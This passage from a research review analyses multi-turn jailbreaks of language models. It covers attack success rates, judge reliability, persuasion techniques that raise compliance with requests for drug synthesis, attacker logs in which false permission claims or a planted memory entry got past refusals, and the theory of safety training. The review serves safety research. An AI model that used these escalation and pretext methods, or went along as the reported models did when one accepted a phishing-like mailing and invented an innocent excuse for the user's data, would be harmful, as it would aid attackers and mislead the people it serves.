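| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo ranks fourth in the first column and first in the last. ActorBreaker lost about half of its success with the smaller budget, because it normally restarts with a new line of questions when one fails. Much of its success therefore depends on the number of attempts. Foot-In-The-Door lost little of its success with the smaller budget but about four-fifths under the stricter scoring. Crescendo achieved eight more of the 159 goals with fewer exchanges, probably by chance, so differences of about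 5 points mean little.

The instructions for the judge that came with Foot-In-The-Door require harmful content with specific details that address the request, so they don't look lenient. That judge and the one from Chain of Attack gave similar rates for most of the other attacks, but the Chain of Attack judge accepted fewer than half as many Foot-In-The-Door replies. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge developed for one attack may become too well fitted to it.

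Requiring three judges to agree can also undercount successes, because one judge's mistake is enough to remove a real one. When *MultiBreak* compared judges with human ratings, its GPT-based judge seldom labeled a harmless reply harmful, but for two models it agreed with people especially rarely. The 17.6 percent for Foot-In-The-Door is therefore probably an underestimate.

Results also depend on which replies the judge sees. In *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), an automatic judge agreed with the majority of three experts on 98 of 100 multi-turn conversations when the judge and the experts assessed only the last reply. The researchers warn that this rule may undercount attacks that spread harmful content over several replies.

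### How much of the escalation result survives

The 71 percent that Li and colleagues report for escalation on GPT-4o also comes from the Foot-In-The-Door attack. Their judge is GPT-4o with the standard JailbreakBench prompt. The original Foot-In-The-Door paper also took its scoring method from JailbreakBench, and Zhang and colleagues adapted their version of that judge from the paper. The judges may differ, since Li and colleagues describe a five-point scale and the adapted judge answers only "safe" or "unsafe". But both derive from JailbreakBench, and the stricter test has not confirmed the 71 percent.

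Some evidence supports JailbreakBench's judging method on single replies. *JailbreakBench* (2024) selected its judge using 300 pairs of prompts and replies, on which three experts agreed about 95 percent of the time. However, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) compared judges on 2,000 hand-labeled replies and found that a different judge prompt matched the human labels more often than JailbreakBench's. That comparison used Llama-3-70B as the judge, so it may not apply to GPT-4o.

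A rough calculation shows how much could be at stake. If stricter scoring removed the same proportion of successes as in Zhang and colleagues' test, the escalation rate would be

71 × 17.6 / 86.8 ≈ 14 percent,

which is close to the 12 percent for direct requests and below the 18 percent for repetition. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, because it applies a reduction from different goals and leaves the other two rates as they were. Still, using one judge for every condition doesn't remove the problem. Direct requests mostly produce plain refusals, which any judge can recognize, while escalation produces long replies that only partly address the goal, and judges disagree most about those.

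The finding that repetition adds little is more reliable, because even a possibly lenient judge scored only 18 percent of goals as successes, and a stricter one would probably score fewer. The ordering result on Llama-3 also looks fairly reliable. All three conditions ended with the same openly harmful question, so a lenient judge was less likely to favor one of them.

The best evidence that escalation works under strict scoring is Crescendo's 67.3 percent success rate on GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues did not test direct requests, so their result doesn't show how much escalation added. But Li and colleagues found that direct requests succeeded only 12 percent of the time on a different set of goals, and the rate on Zhang and colleagues' goals would have to be far higher to match Crescendo's. Crescendo succeeded much less often on the newer GPT-5, so its largest possible advantage over direct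 requests is much smaller there.

### Why persistence fails in one study and succeeds in another

Li and colleagues found that up to ten retries barely helped, but Salmani and Lewis found a steady decline in safe replies under persistent pressure. The number of attempts explains some of this difference, because a small effect per turn can add up over a very long conversation. On GPT-4o, direct requests reached 12 of 100 goals and repetition reached 18. If the first message works as often as a direct request, the retries reached 6 of the remaining 88 goals, or about 0.7 percent per retry. At that rate, 50 retries would bring the total to about 38 percent, though probably less in practice because the tries are not independent.

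The same arithmetic helps explain an apparent conflict in research on pressure without harmful requests. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that 84 percent of the answers that models had given up by the end of a conversation first changed after the first push. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), the chance that a model that had not yet conceded would do so was almost always highest at the first push. But *SPINE* (2026) found that more models' answers collapsed as the number of turns grew. All three can be right, because the total number of concessions can keep rising while the chance of a new one falls.

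But repeated attempts can't explain the early part of the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured. By the sixth reply, 39 to 62 percent of replies were already unsafe, whereas even ten retries had little effect in the other study.

A more likely reason is that the users behaved differently. Li and colleagues' program reworded a fixed request, while Salmani and Lewis's automated user could respond to what the target had just written, for instance by adding context or asking for only part of the information. Salmani and Lewis describe their automated user as repeating the same harmful request, but the conversations are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how much was repetition and how much was escalation.

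Other results suggest that adapting to the target's replies helps. Li and colleagues ran three versions of X-Teaming with the same limits on turns and retries. On GPT-4o, a fixed plan succeeded on 54 percent of goals, a program that chose among several plans on 64 percent, and a language model that revised its approach after reading the conversation on 82 percent. The versions ranked in the same order on the other three targets. They differ in several ways, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference in success. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they swapped parts between attacks. Replacing Crescendo's way of writing messages, which uses the conversation so far, lowered success more than changing its retry rules.

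The studies also differ in scoring, with two opposing effects. Li and colleagues needed only one sufficiently harmful reply per goal, while Salmani and Lewis measured the share of replies that were unsafe. The first method favors the attacker more, which makes the contrast between the studies more surprising. But Salmani and Lewis counted any reply their classifier labeled unsafe, even if it didn't give the user what the goal required.

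Finally, Salmani and Lewis used two goals and three small models, and their goals may have been easier to reach gradually. Their use of open models is a less convincing explanation, since repetition also added little on the open Llama models in the other study. The results suggest that repeating a refused request achieves little, but that a user who adapts to the replies can achieve much more. Neither study tested both approaches on the same model and goals, which would be the most direct test.

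### What a fair test must hold fixed

A fair test of the gap needs the same target model, goals, judge, settings and safeguards in every condition. One attacking model should write all the messages, so that differences in writing skill don't favor one condition.

The query budget must count every restart and every message that reaches the target, including messages the program later deletes. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends setting the number of attempts in advance. Reporting success after each additional message would show how much of the gap depends on the budget.

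Several comparison conditions, all with this budget, would separate the explanations:

| Condition | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| The direct request in many new conversations | The effect of more attempts |
| The request reworded within one conversation | The effect of persistence |
| A long unrelated conversation, then the request | The effect of length |
| Related messages in rising order, then the request | The effect of escalation |
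| The same messages in random order, then the request | The effect of order |

The tester must also treat refusals the same way in every condition, either keeping them in the history or deleting them. An attack that deletes refusals can still be worth testing, but its advantage over plain repetition then includes the benefit of deleting them.

One judge should score all the replies against the original goal, without knowing which condition they came from. Every condition must use the same definition of success, including whether one harmful reply is enough, whether only the last reply counts, and whether harmful content spread over several replies counts. People should check the judge's scores on a sample from each condition, because a judge that is accurate on plain refusals may be much less accurate on the long, partial answers that escalation produces.

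Message order is harder to test in adaptive attacks because each message depends on the model's earlier replies, so shuffling the messages would make the conversation unnatural. Testers can use fixed messages to test the effect of order cleanly, but these understate what a skilled user could do. An adaptive attacker is more realistic, and testers can instruct it to repeat the request in one condition and escalate in another, then check that it did so.

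## Which persuasion techniques raise compliance

A user who adapts to a model's replies can claim expertise, praise the model, invent a deadline or build on an answer the model has already given. An overall success rate doesn't show which of these techniques helped. Psychologists have long studied which techniques work on people, often by making the same request with and without a technique and comparing how many people agree. Researchers now run such experiments on language models.

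### Principles from human psychology

The psychologist Robert Cialdini groups well-known techniques under seven principles:

| Principle | The tendency it relies on |
|---|---|
| Authority | People defer to experts and officials |
| Commitment | People who have taken a position try to act consistently with it |
| Liking | People cooperate with those they like, and praise makes them like someone more |
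| Reciprocity | People feel obliged to return a favor |
| Scarcity | People value what seems rare or about to run out |
| Social proof | People look at what others like them do |
| Unity | People favor members of their own group, such as their family |

Of these techniques, commitment is the closest to gradual persuasion because it needs an earlier step. In *Compliance without pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) reported the original experiments on the foot-in-the-door technique, which is asking for a small favor first in order to win a larger one.

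### Seven principles on three models

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested all seven principles on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, published in May in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Cialdini is a coauthor. All three models came from their makers' smaller, cheaper lines and had reasoning switched on.

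Every request was for help making a regulated drug or chemical. The researchers took substances from official US lists, grouped them by type and ran a pilot on every candidate. They then drew six, each of a different type, from those that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. Compliance with these borderline requests can rise or fall. A technique can't raise compliance with a request that a model always grants, and a modest effect is hard to detect on one that it almost never grants.

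For each principle the researchers wrote a pair of prompts. One used the principle, and the other, the control, was similar in length, tone and context but left it out. They ran every combination 500 times:

3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 prompts × 500 = 126,000 conversations.

Newer models often hedge, so the judge, another language model, rated compliance at three levels: none for a refusal, partial for a reply that named chemicals but withheld key details such as quantities or temperatures, and full for a complete procedure with such details. The judge's ratings agreed well with those of two people (a correlation of about 0.73). *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites the GPT-5 mini results as shares of replies that were not refusals, so the published percentages probably count partial answers as compliance. The scale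 also gives more detailed replies higher ratings, whether or not the chemistry is correct.

Across all conversations, the principles raised compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 percent. The table shows each principle's result beside the result of a smaller pilot study, in which the request was for a mild insult:

| Principle | Three models, control | Three models, with principle | Pilot, control | Pilot, with principle |
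|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 19% | 100% |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 2% | 47% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 90% | 96% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 32% | 72% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 13% | 85% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 28% | 50% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 12% | 23% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The models' reasoning sometimes identified the technique, for instance with a remark that the user was trying to butter the model up, but flattery still raised compliance slightly on average.

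### The pilot study

Most of the same researchers had run the pilot, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a year earlier. It included 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older model without reasoning, which was asked either to call the user a jerk or to give instructions for making restricted substances. With persuasion, compliance across both requests rose from 33.4 to 72.1 percent, or 39 points, compared with 16 points in the later study.

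Meincke and colleagues attribute the smaller rise to the newer models' reasoning and to the harder request, since an insult is easier to obtain than a drug recipe. The pilot's own numbers count against the second reason. In the insult conversations, the average over the seven principles rose from 28.0 to 67.6 percent. If each request supplied half of all the conversations, the rates for restricted substances were

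control: 2 × 33.4 − 28.0 ≈ 39 percent

with a principle: 2 × 72.1 − 67.6 ≈ 77 percent.

That is a rise of about 38 points, almost the same as the 40-point rise for insults. So the difference between the studies more likely comes from the models, the particular substances or the wording of the prompts.

Wording affects how much each principle raises compliance. In the pilot's insult conversations, scarcity added 72 points and authority added 40. In the later study, scarcity added 9 and authority added 10. For this reason, Meincke and colleagues warn against treating the results as a general ranking of the principles.

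### Compared with simply asking

Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19 to 57 percent, although all of them used the same three models and six substances and differed only in the wording around the question. The control for social proof already described the procedure as a common topic in university courses, and it drew more compliance than the prompts that used authority, liking, reciprocity or unity.

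In the published example, the control for commitment is the bare question, which makes it a direct request. It succeeded 47 percent of the time. The prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity beat their own controls but stayed below that level. Measured against the direct request, the gap for authority is negative:

gap = 35 − 47 = −12 percentage points.

Asking outright would have worked better, at least if the prompts for the other substances resemble the published ones. Several of these prompts set the question in a small invented scene, and the scene itself may have made the models more likely to refuse. The matched controls measure the effect of adding a principle to such a scene, not whether the whole message works better than a plain question.

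Scarcity, social proof and commitment raised compliance more than the direct request did, with commitment ahead by the widest margin, 36 points. Only commitment's published example includes an earlier turn. In it, the user first asks about a related substance that the model is more willing to discuss, the history shows a full answer, and the user then asks about the real target. The examples for the other six principles are one message long, so most of the study measures wording within a message and provides little evidence about persuasion over many turns.

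In the commitment experiment, according to Jordan, the researchers scripted the earlier answer, so the model may never have agreed to anything and only read a history in which it had. The control had no earlier turn, so the 36-point difference could in principle come from having any previous exchange. Jordan's own experiment makes that unlikely. When nine models first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic, all nine became less willing to grant the request that followed, by about 18 points on average. Those requests were for opinions about institutions rather than for chemistry, but the results suggest that the content of the earlier answer matters. A later section on how models use their own earlier replies considers whether that answer works as a commitment or simply as an example to continue.

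The result also applies only to borderline requests. Compliance was already 35 percent on the control prompts, and a 16-point increase from there doesn't mean that praise or a deadline would raise compliance from 1 to 17 percent on a request the model almost always refuses.

### Eighteen factors over four turns

*Before the Script, Set the Stage* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to real gradual persuasion because it combines techniques and lets them change from turn to turn. It divides social influence into 18 factors in five families. One family makes the task seem concrete and achievable. The other four use legitimacy, the relationship with the user, pressure, and the benefit of a good answer (called "gain").

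For each harmful goal, a program chose which factors to use in each of up to four turns. A language model wrote the messages around a consistent invented situation, and a judge scored each reply from 1 to 5, where only a 5 counted as success. The program could try up to 24 plans per goal and keep the best. Over 80 goals from HarmBench, a public test set, it succeeded on 42.5 percent against GPT-OSS-120B, 58.8 percent against GPT-5.1 and 75.0 percent against GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.AI. Against three other models, it succeeded on nearly every goal.

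Chen and colleagues report an average of 2.46 messages per goal, but this counts only the plan the program finally selected, so the total number of queries was much larger. The share of replies with full marks also depended on the judge, ranging from 49 to 71 percent when six models rescored the same final replies.

To see which techniques mattered, the researchers removed one family at a time and ran the search again on GLM-4.7:

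| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All factors | 75.0% |
| Without concrete task framing | 56.2% |
| Without gain | 57.5% |
| Without relationship appeals | 71.2% |
| Without pressure | 71.2% |
| Without legitimacy appeals | 77.5% |

The family of techniques that make the request concrete mattered most. Without it, the attack lost 15 of its 60 successes, even though the program could compensate with other techniques. When a conversation had stalled, with a reply that scored 1 or 2, switching to concrete task framing was the only kind of switch that tended to raise the next score on each of GLM-4.7, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B. That evidence comes from 43 switches in total. The family also includes encouragement and a believable context, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of concreteness.

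The finding about appeals to gain may not hold for models other than GLM-4.7. Attacks that appealed to gain in the early turns succeeded less often than attacks that didn't, by 15 points on GPT-5.1 and 41 points on GPT-OSS-120B. These differences are correlations, and they partly reflect which techniques the program tried on the harder goals.

Appeals to legitimacy seem to have added little on GLM-4.7. Chen and colleagues also conclude that some of these appeals can backfire, because the attack's success rate rose by 2.5 points, or two goals out of 80, without them. That difference is well within normal variation, since the attack's success rate on the same model with no defense was 70.0 percent instead of 75.0 in a separate test of defenses. On GPT-OSS-120B, early appeals to legitimacy were associated with more success.

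### What real attackers say

Laboratory attacks are more elaborate than many real ones. *Keep going bro you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco's security research group Talos, analyzes records that AI coding tools left on attackers' machines. The attackers had exposed these files by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Cisco Talos found that most of the time the user simply claimed permission and the model complied. It found no sophisticated tricks for evading refusals. Many users said they owned the equipment they wanted to attack. Others described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The models often accepted such claims without proof, but they frequently required some supposed bug bounty hunters to prove authorization first. One user saved a statement in the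 assistant's long-term memory that all targets had prior approval, so every new conversation began with it.

Some attackers instead concealed the escalation. They spread a risky job over several sessions and files so that no single request revealed the job's purpose, or described hostile actions in neutral words.

In one case, a user was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses, with messages disguised as account updates. The model objected that people in one of the datasets had never signed up for his service, and it called the plan "phishing-adjacent." When he argued that the mailing was legal, the model conceded part of the argument but kept its main objection. He then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of his own service, and the model withdrew the objection completely. It also invented an innocent reason why the datasets had other companies'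 names, although the user had elsewhere described them as other companies' audiences.

Refusals held in other cases. One model asked for written authorization before it would run an exploit against a live website, and it declined to build a fake personnel form for stealing passwords. Another built a basic version of a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but then repeatedly refused to help further. In a third case, an attacker argued at length with a model about finding weaknesses in apps, then gave up and switched to a model without safety tuning, which did the work.

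A success rate can't be calculated from the logs because they come from attackers who carelessly exposed them, and Cisco Talos doesn't report how many requests the models refused. There is also no control condition, so some models might have complied without any claim of permission. The cases do show that attackers outside the laboratory use these claims and that models often accept them without verification.

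### Two explanations

Meincke and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that models learn social patterns from human text. People in such text often defer to experts, return favors and treat relatives more leniently than strangers, so a model trained to predict it also learns which responses tend to follow which cues. Later training on human feedback may strengthen these patterns, because raters reward politeness and cooperation.

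Another possibility is that many of the cues change what the request appears to be. Whether a request is harmful often depends on who is asking and why. A question about a procedure looks like coursework if students commonly study it, and an attack on a server becomes a security test if the user owns the server. A model that believes a false claim of this kind has misjudged the facts rather than yielded to social pressure. The bulk-mail case fits this explanation well, because the user's arguments about the law had little effect and the model complied after one false statement about the addresses.

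It could also explain why claims of permission seem to work for real attackers but added little in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Testing a computer system for weaknesses is legitimate with the owner's consent, so permission affects whether a model should help, but many HarmBench goals would be harmful no matter who asked.

The two explanations differ most clearly over cues that carry no information about the request. Liking relies on praise for the model, which doesn't make a drug recipe any safer. In the published example for reciprocity, the only change is how much effort the user put into notes for the model. Liking and reciprocity each raised compliance by 7 points, which is hard to explain without some learned social pattern. Social proof raised compliance more, by 19 points, but a statement about what students commonly do also gives information about the request. Authority fits this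 division less well, because a question from a famous scientist should look more legitimate than the same question from a stranger, but it raised compliance by only 10 points.

Jordan's main experiment is a harder test of the social explanation. It reverses the foot in the door by using the door-in-the-face technique, in which a person makes a large request, expects a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. In the original 1975 experiment on people, this raised agreement from 16.7 to 50.0 percent. Jordan asked nine models for one negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which one deserves a particular criticism. In one condition this was the first request, and in another it followed an extreme version of the same request, which the models nearly always declined.

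| Model | Asked directly | After declining a larger request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

The three small models in this table are the ones Meincke and colleagues tested. In that study, all seven principles raised the models' compliance, but here this technique clearly lowered it on Claude Haiku 4.5 and had no clear effect on the other two. Models that learned from human text should presumably have absorbed this pattern too, so we can't predict from human text alone which techniques will work. The opposite results for different models suggest that later training has a large influence. The rise on Claude Opus 5 is hard to explain by a change in the request's apparent purpose, because the second request was identical in both conditions.

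The kind of content requested mattered more than the technique. The door-in-the-face technique produced no significant gain on any model when tested on refusals from public test sets, where most requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code. Jordan then took 265 refused requests for usable content, none of them from the most harmful category, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of these in all four attempts. This is not a jailbreak, because the user doesn't get the original content, but it shows that refusals depend strongly on the kind of content a user appears to want.

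Both explanations are probably partly right, and compliance rates alone can't show how much each contributes. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) points out that theories of human influence make more specific predictions, such as thresholds beyond which a message stops working, which can't be detected by a score that records only whether a model yields or resists. A direct test would vary the two kinds of cue separately on the same requests. One condition would add praise or a favor without revealing the user's purpose, and another would state a purpose neutrally, with no social appeal.

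## What safety training optimises and what it leaves uncovered

Jordan's results suggest that a model's training after pretraining strongly influences how it responds to a persuasion technique. Safety tuning is part of that training. It adjusts the model until it scores well on a set of examples, so how firmly the model refuses late in a conversation depends partly on what the score measures and partly on which conversations the examples include.

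### A preference objective in symbols

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave preference training a formula on which many later methods build. Each example has a prompt *x*, a preferred reply *a* and a rejected reply *b*. In safety tuning, *x* might be a request for a forged absence note, *a* a refusal and *b* the note itself. The training program compares the model with a frozen copy from before this stage, called the reference model, and computes a margin:

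*m* = β log [P(*a* | *x*) / P₀(*a* | *x*)] − β log [P(*b* | *x*) / P₀(*b* | *x*)]

P is a reply's probability under the model in training, P₀ is its probability under the reference model, and β is a constant that controls how closely the model must stay to the reference. The margin grows when the refusal becomes more likely than it was, or the note less likely. Training then tries to reduce the loss, which is

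loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−*m*))]

averaged over all examples, where exp(*z*) means e to the power *z* and the logarithms are natural.

At the start, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the refusal's probability and cuts the note's to a tenth, the margin becomes 0.1 × (log 2 + log 10), or about 0.30, and the loss falls to about 0.55. Each training step moves the model most on the pairs it still ranks wrongly.

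The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the formula scores whole replies. It does not account for what the user writes next.

Rafailov and colleagues derived the formula from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, a separate reward model learns from human comparisons to score replies, and the language model learns to maximize

average reward − β × distance from the reference model.

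The second term stops the model from drifting too far from what it was before.

### Fixed prompts and changing histories

In direct preference optimization, the prompt and both replies come from a stored data set. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new replies during training, but the prompts usually still come from a stored set. In a real conversation, the model reads a history that it partly wrote.

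In the invented example of the pupil who never openly asks for a forged note, the pupil's last message only supplies two names for the blanks in a template. Whether filling them in completes a forgery depends on the template, which the assistant wrote a few turns earlier. A developer could store a similar conversation as a training prompt, but if a model words its template differently or asks a question first, the conversation soon differs from any that the developer stored.

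The prompt *x* can contain several turns of dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues trained on 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic, each ending in a pair of replies to compare, but tested the result only on dialogues with one exchange. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also used prompts that could contain several turns, but their model wrote one reply to each prompt, and training adjusted only that reply. They left training over several successive replies to future work.

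Training on a multi-turn prompt can teach a model to refuse after a particular conversation history. But if training scores only one reply per prompt, it doesn't penalize a harmless-looking reply for making a harmful one more likely a few turns later.

### Equal training loss and different risk

*TRACE*, the October 2026 paper on a new training method, measures a model's risk in a conversation as the expected number of unsafe replies over *T* turns. It proves that two models can have the same loss on stored prompts while their risks differ by *T*, the largest difference possible.

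The proof constructs such a pair. Suppose the user's first message is longer than every prompt in the training data. Every later history contains that message, so no history in this conversation matches a training prompt. Take two models that behave identically on the training prompts. On all other inputs, one always replies safely and the other unsafely. Their losses are equal, but over *T* turns the first gives no unsafe replies and the second gives *T*.

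No real model behaves like either of these. Models generalize, and one that has learned to refuse hundreds of harmful requests will usually refuse similar new ones. With *T* = 1, the same argument shows that the loss guarantees nothing about how a model will respond to a new single request. The argument applies to any training on a finite set of examples, including multi-turn examples and the paper's own method. A low loss is therefore not proof of safety, but the argument gives no reason to think that conversations in particular are dangerous.

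Another part of the proof is closer to how models fail in practice. Suppose a rejected reply has two tokens, an agreeable opening and a harmful continuation. Before training, the model writes the opening half the time and then continues harmfully in 90 percent of those cases, so the whole reply has a probability of 45 percent. Training cuts the probability of the opening to 1 in 1,000 but doesn't change how likely the harmful continuation is once the opening is written. The probability of the whole reply falls to 0.09 percent, and the loss improves greatly. But if something in the conversation leads the model to write the opening anyway, it will still continue harmfully 90 percent of the time.

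Some real safety tuning resembles this example. *TRACE* cites research that attributes part of models' weakness to tuning concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply.

### How a small risk adds up

The same paper gives a simple formula for repeated exposure. If a model that has not yet failed has at least probability *p* of failing at each turn, then the probability that it fails at least once in *T* turns is at least

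1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ

With *p* = 0.02 and *T* = 50, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. Over ten turns it is about 18 percent. A model that passes 98 percent of single checks would therefore fail at least once in most 50-turn conversations.

The turns don't have to be independent, but the risk must never fall below *p* while the model is still refusing. That condition may not hold. If each refusal halved the chance of failure at the next turn, from 2 percent to 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the total chance of failure would not exceed 4 percent, however long the conversation. Li and colleagues' finding that ten reworded requests barely raised compliance suggests that the chance per turn was very small, or that it fell.

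In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, the chance of failure must have risen as the conversation grew longer. On the weapons goal, all 60 first replies were safe, but at least 39 percent of the sixth replies were not. If the chance of failure were constant, it would have to be about 8 percent or more per turn to produce this result, and the probability that all 60 first replies were safe would then be below 1 percent.

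### When single requests can protect a conversation

Training on single requests can still reduce risk over many turns, and *TRACE* proves a bound that applies when certain conditions hold:

risk after training ≤ [1 − ρ (1 − exp(2ε − Δ))] × *B* + *L*

*B* is the base risk budget. At each token of a reply, the model from before this training, the base model, has some probability of choosing an unsafe next token. The budget adds up these probabilities over the whole conversation. The other four quantities describe what training achieved:

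| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Coverage, ρ | The share of the budget at points that match a training example with the same harmful intent, where training worked |
| Suppression, Δ | How far training lowered the unsafe probability in those examples, to at most exp(−Δ) of its old value |
| Transfer slack, ε | How much the unsafe probability may differ between the example and the conversation, up to a factor of exp(ε) |
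| Leakage, *L* | Any unsafe probability that training added at points without coverage |

The proof applies the slack twice, once in going from the conversation to the matching training example and once in going back. Suppose the base model has a 20 percent chance of producing an unsafe token at some point in a conversation, with a suppression of 3 and a slack of 0.5. In the matching training example, the base model's chance is at most 20 × 1.65, or 33 percent. Training reduces this to at most 5 percent of its value, or about 1.6 percent. In the conversation, the trained model's chance is then at most 1.6 × 1.65, or about 2.7 percent.

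If coverage is 0.6 and there is no leakage, the bound for the whole conversation is

1 − 0.6 × (1 − exp(1 − 3)) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.865 ≈ 0.48,

or 48 percent of the budget. Other invented values show which quantities matter most:

| Coverage | Suppression | Slack | Bound, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.5 | 48% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1.0 | 62% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | Unlimited | 0.5 | 40% |
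| 0.9 | 3 | 0.5 | 22% |

With a slack of 1.5, the bound doesn't fall at all. Training made unsafe tokens about 20 times less likely in the examples, but the conversation may differ from the examples by a factor of about 4.5 in each direction, and 4.5 × 4.5 is about 20, enough to cancel the reduction. Widening the examples' coverage helps more than unlimited suppression, which helps little because the examples don't cover 40 percent of the budget.

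The two forms of gradual persuasion probably differ in coverage and slack. Under open pressure, the user states the goal, so a training example with the same intent is easy to find, but the surrounding arguments may still change the model's behavior to an uncertain degree. In concealed escalation, the history may not express a harmful intent until late. Its risky points then either match no training example, which lowers coverage, or match one only loosely, which raises the slack. The paper describes this as a general trade-off, in which looser matching covers more points but increases the slack.

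### What the bound does not prove

The researchers never estimated coverage, slack or leakage for a real model, so nobody knows whether the true values are closer to the first row of the table or the third. They report that their method reduced attack success over many turns, which is consistent with the bound but doesn't show that its conditions held. A later section examines those results.

The comparison with the base model is also indirect. The budget is based on how the base model would behave at the same points in the conversations an attacker has with the *trained* model. An attacker's conversations with the base model itself would go differently, so a bound of 48 percent of the budget doesn't mean that training halved the risk.

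The budget can also be very large, because it adds up probabilities over every token. If it were 5, 48 percent of it would allow 2.4 unsafe replies per conversation. A bound above 1 doesn't limit attack success, because the chance of at least one unsafe reply can't exceed 100 percent anyway.

The proof also assumes suppression, but a lower training loss doesn't guarantee that every unsafe token in the examples became less likely. The bound doesn't guarantee lasting protection either. Although the number of turns doesn't appear in the condition for a reduction, coverage, slack and leakage can all get worse as a conversation grows.

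### Whether safety data are single-turn

One of the best-known public collections of safety data includes conversations of several turns, although researchers often explain weak refusals in conversation by saying that such data consist of single requests. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, published 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models by 324 paid workers. They asked the workers for four-turn conversations on a single topic. Most conversations had one to four turns, and some were longer.

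After each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic used comparisons from one group of these attacks to train a model that scores replies for harmlessness, and used those scores in reinforcement learning. Among models trained this way, which ranged from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, larger ones were harder to attack. The other kinds of model in the study did not become harder to attack with size.

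These data still don't consistently show conversations being handled well. If both replies in a comparison are harmful, the model learns only which one is less bad. Bai and colleagues note that the harmlessness conversations become less desirable as they go on, which helped in exploring bad behavior but was "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior." The conversations are also short. *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (2025) gathered 268,403 multi-turn conversations from 12 sources, with 88 percent of the conversations coming from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and they averaged 3.2 turns. Salmani and Lewis, by contrast, followed some conversations for 51 turns.

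Later users of Anthropic's red-team dialogues sometimes removed the conversation altogether. For a 2023 study described below, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt adapted test requests from the dialogues into standalone prompts.

Other public collections contain only single requests. *BeaverTails* is one that researchers also use to train safety classifiers. In a sample of 8,000 of its prompts, described in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026), the median prompt had 12 tokens. For models that also process images, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, write that single-turn data and dialogues built from fixed templates still dominate safety training. Their comparison of data sets supports this in part. The table combines some of its figures with those for text collections and for MINT-Safe, a set introduced in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*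 (2026):

| Data set | Content | Size | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-team attacks | Text | 38,961 | Mostly 1 to 4 |
| XGuard-Train | Text | 30,126 | Several |
| SafeMTData | Text | 2,273 | Several |
| SPA-VL | Text and images | 100,788 | 1 |
| BeaverTails-V | Text and images | 30,000 | 1 |
| STEER, training parts | Text and images | 14,934 | About 6 on average |
| InterSafe-V | Text and images | 11,770 | 4 on average |
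| MINT-Safe | Text and images | 11,270 | Several |

Recent projects keep adding to the existing multi-turn safety data, but they often reuse material from single-turn sets. STEER and MINT-Safe, for example, both expand requests or scenarios from single-turn sets, including SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V, into dialogues, which adds new conversation histories but few new kinds of harm.

Most multi-turn datasets also keep their conversation histories fixed. *MUSE* (2025) builds preference pairs from attacks on a model. Each pair contains an unsafe reply and a safer rewrite, with the dialogue so far as the prompt. The formula above still applies, with a longer *x*. Training on these pairs teaches the model how to respond after those particular histories. Hu and colleagues object that the attacker in such data can't react to the model being trained, so they update the conversations during training.

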